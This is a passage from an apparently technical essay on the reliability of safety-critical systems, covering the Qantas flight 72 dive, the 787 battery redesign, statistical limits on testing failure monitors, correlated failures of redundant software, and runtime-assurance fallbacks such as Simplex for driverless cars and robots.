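On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for more than three years, and its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the dive to two problems, one in a sensor unit and one in the software that used its data.

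The A330 has three of these units, which supply the flight control computers with airspeed, altitude and other measurements. One measurement is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, so the computers automatically lower the nose when the measured angle is dangerously high. Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid.

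Airbus had built a filter to keep bad readings away from the controls. For most measurements the computers simply used the middle of the three values. They could not safely do this with the angle of attack, because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote an accurate sensor 1. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with extra checks. The spikes got past those checks as follows:

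1. A first spike took unit 1's reading far from the middle value. The computers stopped using new readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the reading had stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers would have rejected unit 1's air data for the rest of the flight. The spike was shorter than that.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers used the next readings from units 1 and 2 without checking them against the middle value, and without the usual limit on how fast the result could change.
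4. At that moment a second spike was present. Unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave the true value, 2.3 degrees, so the average came to about 26 degrees.
5. Two protective functions responded to the false angle. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

The filter had worked well. In September 2006 the same sensor unit had produced spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path, and on flight 72 the filter removed nearly all the spikes. The computers also had considerable redundancy, including a second channel in each that checked the first and ran software written by a different team. But both teams had worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the second spike, which made this a common-cause failure.

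The sensor unit's failure has occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. Investigators worked out that its processor was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, but they never found the trigger. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and could not tell whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. The ATSB noted that without knowing the exact mechanism, the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had little scope to redesign the unit to prevent the failure. The company improved the unit's self-test to make it more likely to detect the failure and stop sending data.

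Airbus was in a better position because it understood exactly what was wrong with the filter. Eight days after the accident, it told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure that December, the crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. It also reviewed how the computers handled spikes of different sizes, lengths and frequencies in the units' other measurements, and changed several of the filters for those measurements.

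Flight 72 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that mitigation can replace understanding the cause. Airbus never learned what made the sensor unit fail, but it learned why the failure made the aircraft dive, and it fixed that problem.

### How bad the dive could have been

The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. Together, the two protective functions could move the elevators by at most 10 degrees, and on flight 72 they moved them the full 10. A much larger false angle of attack would have been less dangerous, because the computers switched one of the functions off above 30 degrees.

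The danger was even smaller near the ground. Below 500 feet, the first function acted only after the angle had looked dangerous for two seconds, by which time the filter would have rejected any unit whose reading had stayed wrong for more than one second. The second function worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. When Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

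On these grounds the ATSB classed the event as "hazardous", which put the flaw within the certification limits. The guidance allows a hazardous event up to once in 10 million flight hours, and A330s and their sister model, the A340, had flown 28 million hours with one such dive. If the dive could have destroyed the aircraft, it would have been classed as "catastrophic", and the same rate would have been about 36 times the limit.

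Seat belts were another barrier, and they work equally well whether the cause is turbulence, a pilot's mistake or a false angle-of-attack reading. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and injuries were far more common and more severe among people who were not strapped in.

### What the engineers had to know

The original 787 battery already had spacing and insulation between its cells, and the A330 already had its filter. Neither barrier depended on knowing why a cell or a sensor unit would fail, but both barriers failed because the engineers were mistaken about other things.

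Engineers can estimate the worst effect of the battery failure without knowing what starts the fire. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would make a single cell vent, without fire. The NTSB quoted industry guidance that, where a wrong assumption could be dangerous, designers can show that the design limits the consequences even if the assumption is wrong. The steel enclosure does this because it allows for the whole battery going into thermal runaway. The battery's eight cells hold a fixed amount of charge and flammable material, so there is a limit to what they can release.

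Engineers also have to know every path by which the damage can spread. The battery redesign dealt with heat passing to the next cell, current arcing to the case, and gas and smoke reaching the cabin. On the A330, the failure spread through incorrect data, and the engineers had not traced every sequence of numbers through the filter. The ATSB thought they would probably have found the gap if they had systematically tried all types of input, especially when the filter was switching modes. It accepted that this would be hard to do for a whole flight control system, but thought it more reasonable for one small, critical part.

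The barrier must also hold under the conditions it will meet in use. Boeing's assumption about the single cell rested largely on one test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell to short-circuit it. The neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. However, the battery was a pre-production model at an ordinary temperature, and its case was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft. After the fires, US and Japanese investigators repeated the test. The runaway spread at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and also at 30°C with the case grounded. It did not spread at 30°C with the case ungrounded, the closest match to the original test.

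The nail was a good idea because it produces a short circuit on demand, so engineers can test the barrier without knowing what causes short circuits in service. A maker who has not found the trigger can use this kind of test to support premise 3, that one can demonstrate a cut in harm without knowing the cause. However, the artificial failure has to be at least as severe as the real one, and in 2006 it was less severe.

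Barriers also need maintenance, which matters for premise 4, that the reduction in harm will last. The FAA's order required airlines to add replacement of the enclosure's burst discs to their maintenance programmes. But a new and unknown cause of short circuits would not weaken the enclosure, as long as the battery inside stayed the same.

### A driving system in place of the battery

An enclosure like the one Boeing put around the 787 battery would not work for learned software that drives a car and has an unexplained failure. Boeing could shut in the battery's smoke and heat, which nobody wants, and still draw electricity through a cable. The driving software does harm through steering, acceleration and braking, which are also the only ways it does anything useful, so a box that kept its bad commands from reaching the wheels would also stop the good ones. The amount of energy is not the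 main difficulty, since a fully charged 787 battery stores about 8 megajoules, more than nine times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 65 miles per hour.

Engineers could limit the size of the car's commands, as the A330's design limited its protective functions to 10 degrees of elevator. But even a gentle manoeuvre can be dangerous because of where it takes the car. A freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a car that could never accelerate sideways at more than a gentle 1 metre per second squared could still move across into a closed lane in under four seconds. A limit tight enough to prevent this would prevent every other lane change too.

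The surroundings also affect how much harm a brief error can do. Flight 72 lost 690 feet in its first dive and still had more than 36,000 feet below it. A road worker may be standing two metres from traffic, so even a small, brief error by a car can be fatal. A car can also kill by continuing straight at a steady speed when it should brake, and limiting the size of its commands can't prevent that.

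The battery engineers' approach suggests a test, which is whether a machine could hurt anyone if its software always chose the most harmful action the machine's limits allow. If it could not, the cause of the software's errors would hardly matter for safety. An industrial robot arm inside a locked cage would pass, provided that the cage is strong enough and the arm stops when someone opens the door. A light delivery robot that moves at walking pace might come close. A car on a freeway would fail, because the software could cause a serious crash within seconds.

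The ways harm can spread from a car are also harder to list. If a car brakes for no reason, two vehicles behind it may collide with each other without touching it, and what happens next depends on how other drivers react. Boeing could define a boundary around the battery and examine everything that crossed it, but a car in traffic has no obvious boundary of that kind.

Barriers still help on the road. Seat belts and airbags protect the people in the car, and concrete walls and crash-cushion trucks protect road crews. But each protects only some people in some kinds of crash, and the car's maker does not decide where road crews put the walls and trucks.

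To limit harm more widely, a barrier has to distinguish a dangerous manoeuvre from a safe one before the car completes it. The equivalent check on the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine needed only one measurement, the radiation in a single pulse. A check on freeway driving depends on knowing where the lanes, cones and people are, and the driving software may have got exactly that wrong.

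## Monitors that must recognise a failure nobody can explain

A monitor can detect that something is going wrong without any theory of why, but its designers must know some difference between a failing system and a working one. They usually reduce what the monitor observes to a single score and choose a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes it. In *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, the score measures how much a run differs from successful ones, and an alarm during a run that would have succeeded counts as false.

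### What the designers have to know

Some monitors check an output or a measurement against physical rules. If a car's software reports that a lorry ahead has jumped 50 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, something is wrong with the software or the sensors, whatever the reason. The designers have to know what is physically possible, including in emergencies.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case in which a monitor's designers misjudged which data were implausible. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor was checking the data on one of the aircraft's electronic links, and its designers had treated a roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor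 worked as specified and signalled a fault in the link, which triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while.

Other monitors compare the system with a second channel, a separate component that does the same job or part of it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental driverless golf cart that measured distances with both a stereo camera and lidar, which times reflected laser pulses. A disagreement shows that at least one measurement is wrong but not which one. The engineers chose to trust the lidar more and use the camera as a check. This works well only if the two channels are rarely wrong at the same time.

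A third approach is to estimate how uncertain the system is. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) did this for a simulated car by recording which parts of the camera image most influenced its steering. In normal driving these were mostly the edges of the road. Shortly before a failure, the influence often spread to the background, and the monitor converted such changes into an uncertainty score. It predicted up to 98 per cent of more than 350 simulated failures, as much as three seconds ahead. Any such monitor will give a low score when the network is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty, for example when it confidently treats a closed lane as open.

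Designers can also look for inputs unlike the training data. One method is to train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the size of the error indicates how unusual an image is. This requires no knowledge of the driving network, which is also its main limitation. Stocco and colleagues point out that such monitors miss failures caused by inadequate training or a flaw in the network when the input looks ordinary. They created failures by altering the driving network. Their own monitor, which used information from inside the network, predicted on average 85 per cent more of these failures than a monitor that used only the images.

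An experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be a poor way to predict failure. A robot that had learned to close a box succeeded in 91 per cent of runs with familiar boxes, and a monitor that looked for unfamiliar inputs caught only a quarter of the failures. With boxes of a different size, the robot still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in every run. It had detected the change of box, but its alarms did not indicate whether the robot would fail.

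It is hard to choose among these methods without knowing why a failure happens. Waymo offered two possible explanations for its cars entering closed lanes. If some closures look unlike anything in the training data, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might work. It probably wouldn't help if the closures look ordinary and the software gives too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Engineers who don't know the cause can run several monitors at once, but the false alarms add up.

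### How little a few failures can prove

Engineers can also skip the theory and test a monitor on recordings of known failures. The trouble is that a rare failure leaves few recordings. Suppose that a monitor's true coverage is *d* and that the known failures are a fair, independent sample of those to come. The monitor then catches all *n* of them with probability *d*ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent lower bound on coverage is the value of *d* at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

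d = 0.05^(1/n)

| Known failures, all caught | 95% lower bound on coverage |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The A330 sensor failure behind the Qantas accident has occurred three times. A monitor that recognised all three cases could still have a coverage as low as 37 per cent. In the earlier worked example, where the monitor had a coverage of 90 per cent, the car caused 0.049 harmful events per million miles. At 37 per cent it would cause about 0.15, not far below the 0.2 of a car with no monitor. Establishing a lower bound of 95 per cent on coverage takes 59 failures if the monitor recognises them all, and 93 if it misses one.

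Waymo has more cases to work with. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes in 24 reported events between April and November 2026, and a monitor that caught all of them would have a lower bound of 88 per cent on its detection rate. But the events came in clusters, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If several cars met much the same closure in the same light, they provide little more information than one car would. The 13 events of April and May fell on only three dates, so in the worst case they count as three independent failures, and the bound from catching them all is again 37 per cent instead of 79.

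The engineers must also set aside some of the 24 failures for testing. If they adjust the threshold until the monitor catches all 24, they can't tell from that result whether it would catch a new one.

Even a large sample of failures may not include every cause. If Waymo's school bus incidents have two causes, as seems likely, a monitor tested on a hundred incidents with the first cause might have missed every incident with the second. Without an explanation, nobody can tell whether the next failure will resemble the recorded ones.

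The obvious solution is to produce more failures, as Fritz Hager could with the Therac-25 once he knew the trigger. Engineers who don't know the trigger can inject the effect instead, as GS Yuasa did with the nail. In driving software, they could alter the car's internal map so that a closed lane appears open, then count how often the monitor detects the error.

Testing a monitor with injected errors could make it look better than it is. Suppose that in real failures low sun hides the cones from the camera, and that the monitor uses the same camera. If an engineer corrupts the map when the sun is high, the monitor can still detect the cones and raise the alarm. The test leaves out the low sun that would have disabled the monitor too, and the engineer would have to know that it plays a part in the failure to include it.

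Choosing which faults to inject is also difficult. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues simulated memory faults by flipping two bits in a single number inside a driving network. One of their networks had about 21 billion possible faults of this kind. The simulated car crashed in 5.9 per cent of runs when they chose 1,000 faults at random, and in 14 per cent when they chose faults from the 50 numbers that mattered most to the network's accuracy.

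They also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that returns control to the driver when its safety checker finds a problem. Random faults led to a hazard, such as following too closely or leaving the lane, in 2.6 per cent of runs, while faults in the 50 most important numbers did so in 22.7 per cent. Yet the system returned control slightly less often with faults in those 50 numbers (18.3 per cent of runs) than with random faults (21.4 per cent). Testing only random faults would not have shown how poorly the checker responded to the worst ones.

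### Why two channels fail together

Engineers have known for decades that multiplying the failure rates of two separately built channels usually gives the wrong answer, because the result is only valid if the channels fail independently. A maker may use this calculation when there are too few failures to measure coverage directly. If the driving software and a second channel each misread one closure in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives one closure in 100 million that both misread.

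The standard explanation comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, set it out step by step. Some situations are harder than others. Let θ, the difficulty of a situation, be the probability that a channel built in a given way fails in it. Two channels built separately in that same way both fail in that situation with probability θ × θ, or θ². So far they are independent. To get the overall probability of joint failure, one has to average θ² over all the situations that the system will meet:

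E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs. The first term on the right is the product of the two channels' failure probabilities. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It is zero if every situation is equally hard and positive otherwise, so when difficulty varies, the probability that both channels fail together is higher than that product.

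Suppose that θ is 0.01 in 1 per cent of situations, say those with low sun, and zero in the rest. A single channel then fails in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of situations, or one in 10,000. Both fail in 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.000001, or one in a million, instead of the one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent. When one channel fails, the situation must be a hard one, where the other channel fails once in a hundred times instead of once in 10,000. As a monitor, the second channel would therefore have a coverage of 99 per cent instead of 99.99 per cent.

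The gap widens as failures become more concentrated. If θ is 0.5 in one situation in 5,000 and zero elsewhere, a single channel still fails in one situation in 10,000, but the second channel now misses half of the first one's failures. The errors of learned components tend to be concentrated in this way. A failure can be very rare overall and still almost certain whenever its trigger is present, and a second network with similar training is then close to useless as a monitor.

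In the 1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used the same method for signals around Gothenburg. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

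They then ran all 27 of the students' programs on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

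Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. To determine whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Different people had found the same things difficult, and the researchers did not think the specification was to blame for any of these mistakes.

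Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising their result. They had studied one fairly small problem, and mostly students with little professional experience, although the most experienced programmer made some of the same mistakes as the others. They did not conclude that a second program is worthless. Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were less reliable than some single programs. A maker puts one particular system on the road, so a good average is a weak guarantee that its system will be reliable.

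The natural response is to make the channels deliberately different. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two channels, A and B, each with its own difficulty in each situation:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the situations that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Unlike the variance, it can be negative, and then the two channels fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose a camera fails only in the 1 per cent of situations with low sun, with probability 0.01, and a lidar fails with the same probability only in a different 1 per cent, with heavy spray from the road. If the two conditions never occur together, the sensors never fail together. If the conditions overlap in one situation in a thousand, both sensors fail once in 10 million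 situations, a tenth as often as two cameras would but ten times more often than if their failures were independent.

So a lidar is probably a better check on a camera than another camera is. How much better depends on the overlap, and estimating that requires knowing which situations are hard for each channel. That knowledge is already a good part of knowing the trigger. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence when the required reliability is very high. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly advise engineers working on driverless cars to use different sensors and different networks, but not to assume that they fail independently.

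### A checker simple enough to be perfect

The best answer to the problem of shared failures is a second channel so simple that its builders may be able to show that it has no faults, or at least that it probably has none. The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where two systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no mistakes. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

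Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". By perfect they mean that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex main channel fails in a given situation, and p_B the probability that the simple checker is imperfect. The two can fail together only if the main channel fails and the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect checker fails every time the main channel does. This gives

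P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here the probability that the main channel fails can be multiplied by the probability that the checker is imperfect, because whether the checker is perfect doesn't depend on the situation. Low sun can make the main channel fail and would make a second camera more likely to fail, but it can't make a perfect checker imperfect. If the main channel fails once in 1,000 times and there is a 1 per cent chance that the checker is imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000. Nobody has to know why the main channel fails, or which situations are hard for it.

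The bound still leaves out failures caused by something the two channels share, such as a sensor or a mistaken idea of what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for these and suggest a value of one in 100,000, which doubles the total in the example. If both channels were better, this term would make up most of the total. It could also be much larger in a driverless car. Suppose the car fails twice per million miles, as in the earlier example, and one failure in ten begins with a sensor that the checker also uses. Then even an otherwise perfect checker misses 0.2 failures per million miles, and its coverage is only 90 per cent.

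The value of p_B is also hard to estimate. A checker either has a fault or does not, so the probability expresses how strongly the assessors believe that it has none. Their evidence would be a simple design, mathematical proofs about the code and a long series of tests without a failure, since a single failure would prove that the checker has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. They considered values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, and used the most cautious of these in their example.

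The builders now need to understand the checker and its specification rather than the main channel. A proof can show that the checker meets its specification, as it would have for the monitor on flight 903, but not that the specification is right.

The same difficulty arose on another aircraft on 8 February 2005, when two of the four engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that supplied them had run dry. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled its transfer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel in the engines' tanks and could have warned the crew, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this was probably to avoid false alarms. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among all the tanks, which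 would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and caused few false alarms. To choose that check, an engineer has to understand fuel systems but not the fault in the computer.

For cars, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, built a checker that detects obstacles without trying to identify them. Driving networks usually determine in one step whether an object is present and what kind it is, so confusion about the kind can make the car miss the object altogether. The checker is a much simpler program that runs beside Apollo, Baidu's complex driving system, which still does the ordinary driving. It groups lidar points into objects by fixed geometric rules. If it finds an obstacle in the car's path that Apollo has missed, it overrides Apollo and prevents the collision.

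No part of the program is trained, so engineers can analyse it and state what it is certain to detect. The guarantee holds only under conditions that the designers must list and the car must check while driving. In simulation, the system behaved safely and predictably as long as these conditions held. It covers one kind of failure, an overlooked obstacle ahead, which Bansal and colleagues chose because it recurs in real collisions.

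Such a checker could stop a car in a closed lane before it hit a worker or a parked truck, regardless of why the car was there. But it would not keep the car out of the lane, because the gap between two cones contains no obstacle. At 65 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop, so the guarantee would have to hold for a person at least that far away, and would not help someone who stepped out closer than that.

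A checker that kept the car out would need a rule for when a lane is closed. A straight line of cones across the lane is easy to describe, but road crews also use barrels, signs, parked trucks and hand signals, and wind sometimes moves the cones. A rule simple enough to prove correct will miss some of these closures or stop the car at lanes that are open. A more flexible rule would probably need a neural network, and nobody could then claim that the checker was perfect. For this failure, Littlewood and Rushby's result supports a checker that protects people from the worst consequence, but not one that prevents the failure itself.

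### What monitors achieved in 2026

Where no simple rule can recognise a failure, makers have to use learned monitors and measure how well they work. Most recent experiments are on robots moved by a neural network, called a policy. Some results look impressive.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests a monitor that reads several thousand signals from inside a policy. The test used 77 failures held out of the monitor's training and 88 successful runs. It caught 99 per cent of the failures, and a comparison monitor caught 95 per cent.

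The monitor in *OGAM* (2026) checks whether a policy is paying attention to the right object. The researchers reworded the instructions to make robots fail. Four policies had carried out all ten original instructions, but with the new wording their success rates fell to between 48 and 92 per cent. The monitor detected between 87 and 100 per cent of failures, depending on the policy. In most of the failures it did not detect, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it, which a check on attention is unlikely to detect.

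*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the source of the box experiment, also describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two methods. One looks for erratic movements, and the other uses a model that can interpret images to check whether the robot is making progress. Together they caught every failure but also raised more false alarms.

| Source | Monitor | Failures missed | False alarms, as a share of successful runs |
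|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Named internal signals | 1% | 3% |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Comparison monitor | 5% | 6% |
| *OGAM* | Attention to the right object | 0–13% | 3–5% |
| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Sentinel | 0% | 13% |
| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Unfamiliar inputs, usual boxes | 75% | 2% |
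| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Unfamiliar inputs, resized boxes | 0% | 100% |

These results support premise 2 of the argument for substitution, that a maker can reduce harm without knowing the cause of a failure. None of the monitors contains an explanation of why the policy fails, yet the best of them catch nearly every failure in their tests. The tests also give better evidence of high coverage than three or ten failures could. If the 99 per cent means that 76 of 77 failures were caught, the 95 per cent lower bound on coverage is about 94 per cent.

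The researchers could collect so many failures because their robots fail often, or because they knew how to make them fail, by changing the wording of an instruction or the size of a box. A carmaker with a rare and unexplained failure cannot collect examples in either way. Catching most failures caused by new wording is also weak evidence that a monitor will catch failures with an unknown trigger.

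False alarms are a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. The runs in the *OGAM* experiment lasted less than a minute, so it is generous to assume that a car's monitor would raise a false alarm in only 3 per cent of 100-mile drives. Even that rate would produce 300 false alarms per million miles. In the worked example, one needless fallback in a thousand does harm, so the false alarms would cause 0.3 harmful events per million miles, compared with 0.2 for a car without a monitor. With two real failures over the same distance, about one alarm in 150 would be genuine. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more failures, and the published rates do not show how many.

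Experiments on driving are less encouraging so far. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors for a network that maps lanes and for another that plans the car's path. A failure meant a large error in the map or the path, not necessarily a crash. The results are in AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Monitors that read the networks' internal signals reached 0.780 for the map and 0.868 for the path. Monitors without those signals did better, reaching 0.825 and 0.924.

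Looking inside the network was unnecessary, which is good news for makers who cannot interpret theirs. But an AUROC of 0.924 is far below what a car needs. Advani does not give miss and false alarm rates, but they can be roughly estimated. If the scores for failures and successes followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC that caught 95 per cent of failures would also raise an alarm in about 35 per cent of the cases where nothing was wrong.

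The timing of an alarm also matters. The best robot monitor in the table typically raised its alarm ten steps after the failure began. That may be early enough for a robot arm that has fumbled a cup, but a car might already be in the closed lane. Even a prompt alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) measures this separately by returning a robot to an earlier state and comparing the results of different interventions from there.

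## Fallback behaviour and the hazards it brings

After an alarm, a simpler controller or a person usually takes over, which doesn't require an explanation of the failure. In the formula for residual risk, the fallback determines *f*, the chance that it succeeds after a genuine alarm, and *h*, the chance that it does harm after a false one. Both depend heavily on where the car is and what is around it.

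### The Simplex design

Engineers have worked out one kind of fallback, the Simplex architecture, in enough detail to prove properties of it. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to about 20 years earlier. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a controller while it runs and overriding it if necessary.

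*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with two controllers and a switch that decides which controller's commands reach the machine. The main controller does the ordinary work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has verified that it is safe. The backup controller does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, so engineers can verify it.

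The switch must act before anything has visibly gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but no backup can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a "safe set", which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine out of trouble for good. Many times a second, the switch does the following:

1. It takes the main controller's next command and predicts where that command would put the machine a moment later.
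2. It checks whether the predicted state is in the safe set.
3. If it is, the command goes through.
4. If it is not, the backup takes over at once. The machine is still in the safe set, because the previous check made sure of that, so the backup can still succeed.

A machine that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can install a new neural network without redoing the proof. This is about as good as a theoretical argument can be for premise 2, that a maker can reduce harm without knowing the cause of a failure.

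### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the machine will never break the safety rules its designers wrote down, whatever the main controller commands. It rests on these assumptions:

- The switch and the backup work correctly. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller.
- The machine moves roughly as the model predicts, for instance because the road is as dry as the model assumes.
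- The sensors report correctly where the machine is and what is near it.
- Other people and vehicles behave no worse than the designers allowed for.

The assumption about sensors causes the most trouble for driverless cars. Hobbs and colleagues discuss Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its designers had to make sure that a navigation fault could not make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. In a car, neural networks often handle perception as well as driving. If a network classifies a closed lane as open, and the switch relies on that output, the switch will accept a path into the lane. Simplex can therefore contain unexplained errors in choosing a manoeuvre much better than those in perceiving the road.

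The guarantee also covers only harms that the designers wrote a rule against. Hobbs and colleagues call the requirement that a fallback should not cause other kinds of harm "innocuity". The requirements for Auto GCAS rank doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and they forbid the automatic pull-up during landing or mid-air refuelling.

Engineers may also be able to prove the backup safe only from a small set of states, in which case it often interrupts the main controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarged this set for mobile robots by switching between several backups. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller drove. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*,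 Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that even the backup can be a neural network if the system checks its plans while running. When a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines with learned components, because prior testing and verification cannot reveal everything they will do. Hobbs and colleagues are more guarded. They think runtime assurance such as Simplex adds confidence, but they still want some confidence in the main controller.

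### Stopping in time

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe set has a simple formula. If the car's speed is *v*, the delay before it brakes is *t* and its braking is *a*, the distance to the obstacle must be at least

vt + v²/(2a)

At 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour), the car travels 14.5 metres during a half-second delay before it begins to brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes 29²/12, or about 70 metres, so the car needs about 85 metres to stop.

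Suppose it recognises the hazard only at 60 metres. After the delay, 45.5 metres remain, and it reaches the hazard at √(29² − 2 × 6 × 45.5), or about 17 metres per second (38 miles per hour). That is easily fast enough to kill a road worker, even though the backup has done exactly what its designers promised.

| Situation | Speed on reaching the hazard |
|---|---|
| Recognised at 85 m | 0 |
| Recognised at 60 m | 17 m/s |
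| Recognised at 85 m, but a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 17 m/s |
| Recognised at 85 m, but the car waits one more second before braking | 19 m/s |

The designer can also make the car drive more slowly near closures. At 24 metres per second it needs exactly 60 metres to stop, so if it can't recognise closures more than 60 metres away, it should not exceed that speed near them.

The calculation treats a stationary car as safe, but on a freeway, the driver behind may not expect a car to stop in a lane of moving traffic.

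### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the smallest possible risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the standard defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In the accident he reconstructed, the robotaxi's attempt to reach this condition made a woman's injuries much worse.

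On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped within two seconds, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

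The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after side impacts. A camera on the side of the car showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not detect that she was trapped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The investigators Cruise hired reported no hardware or software failure.

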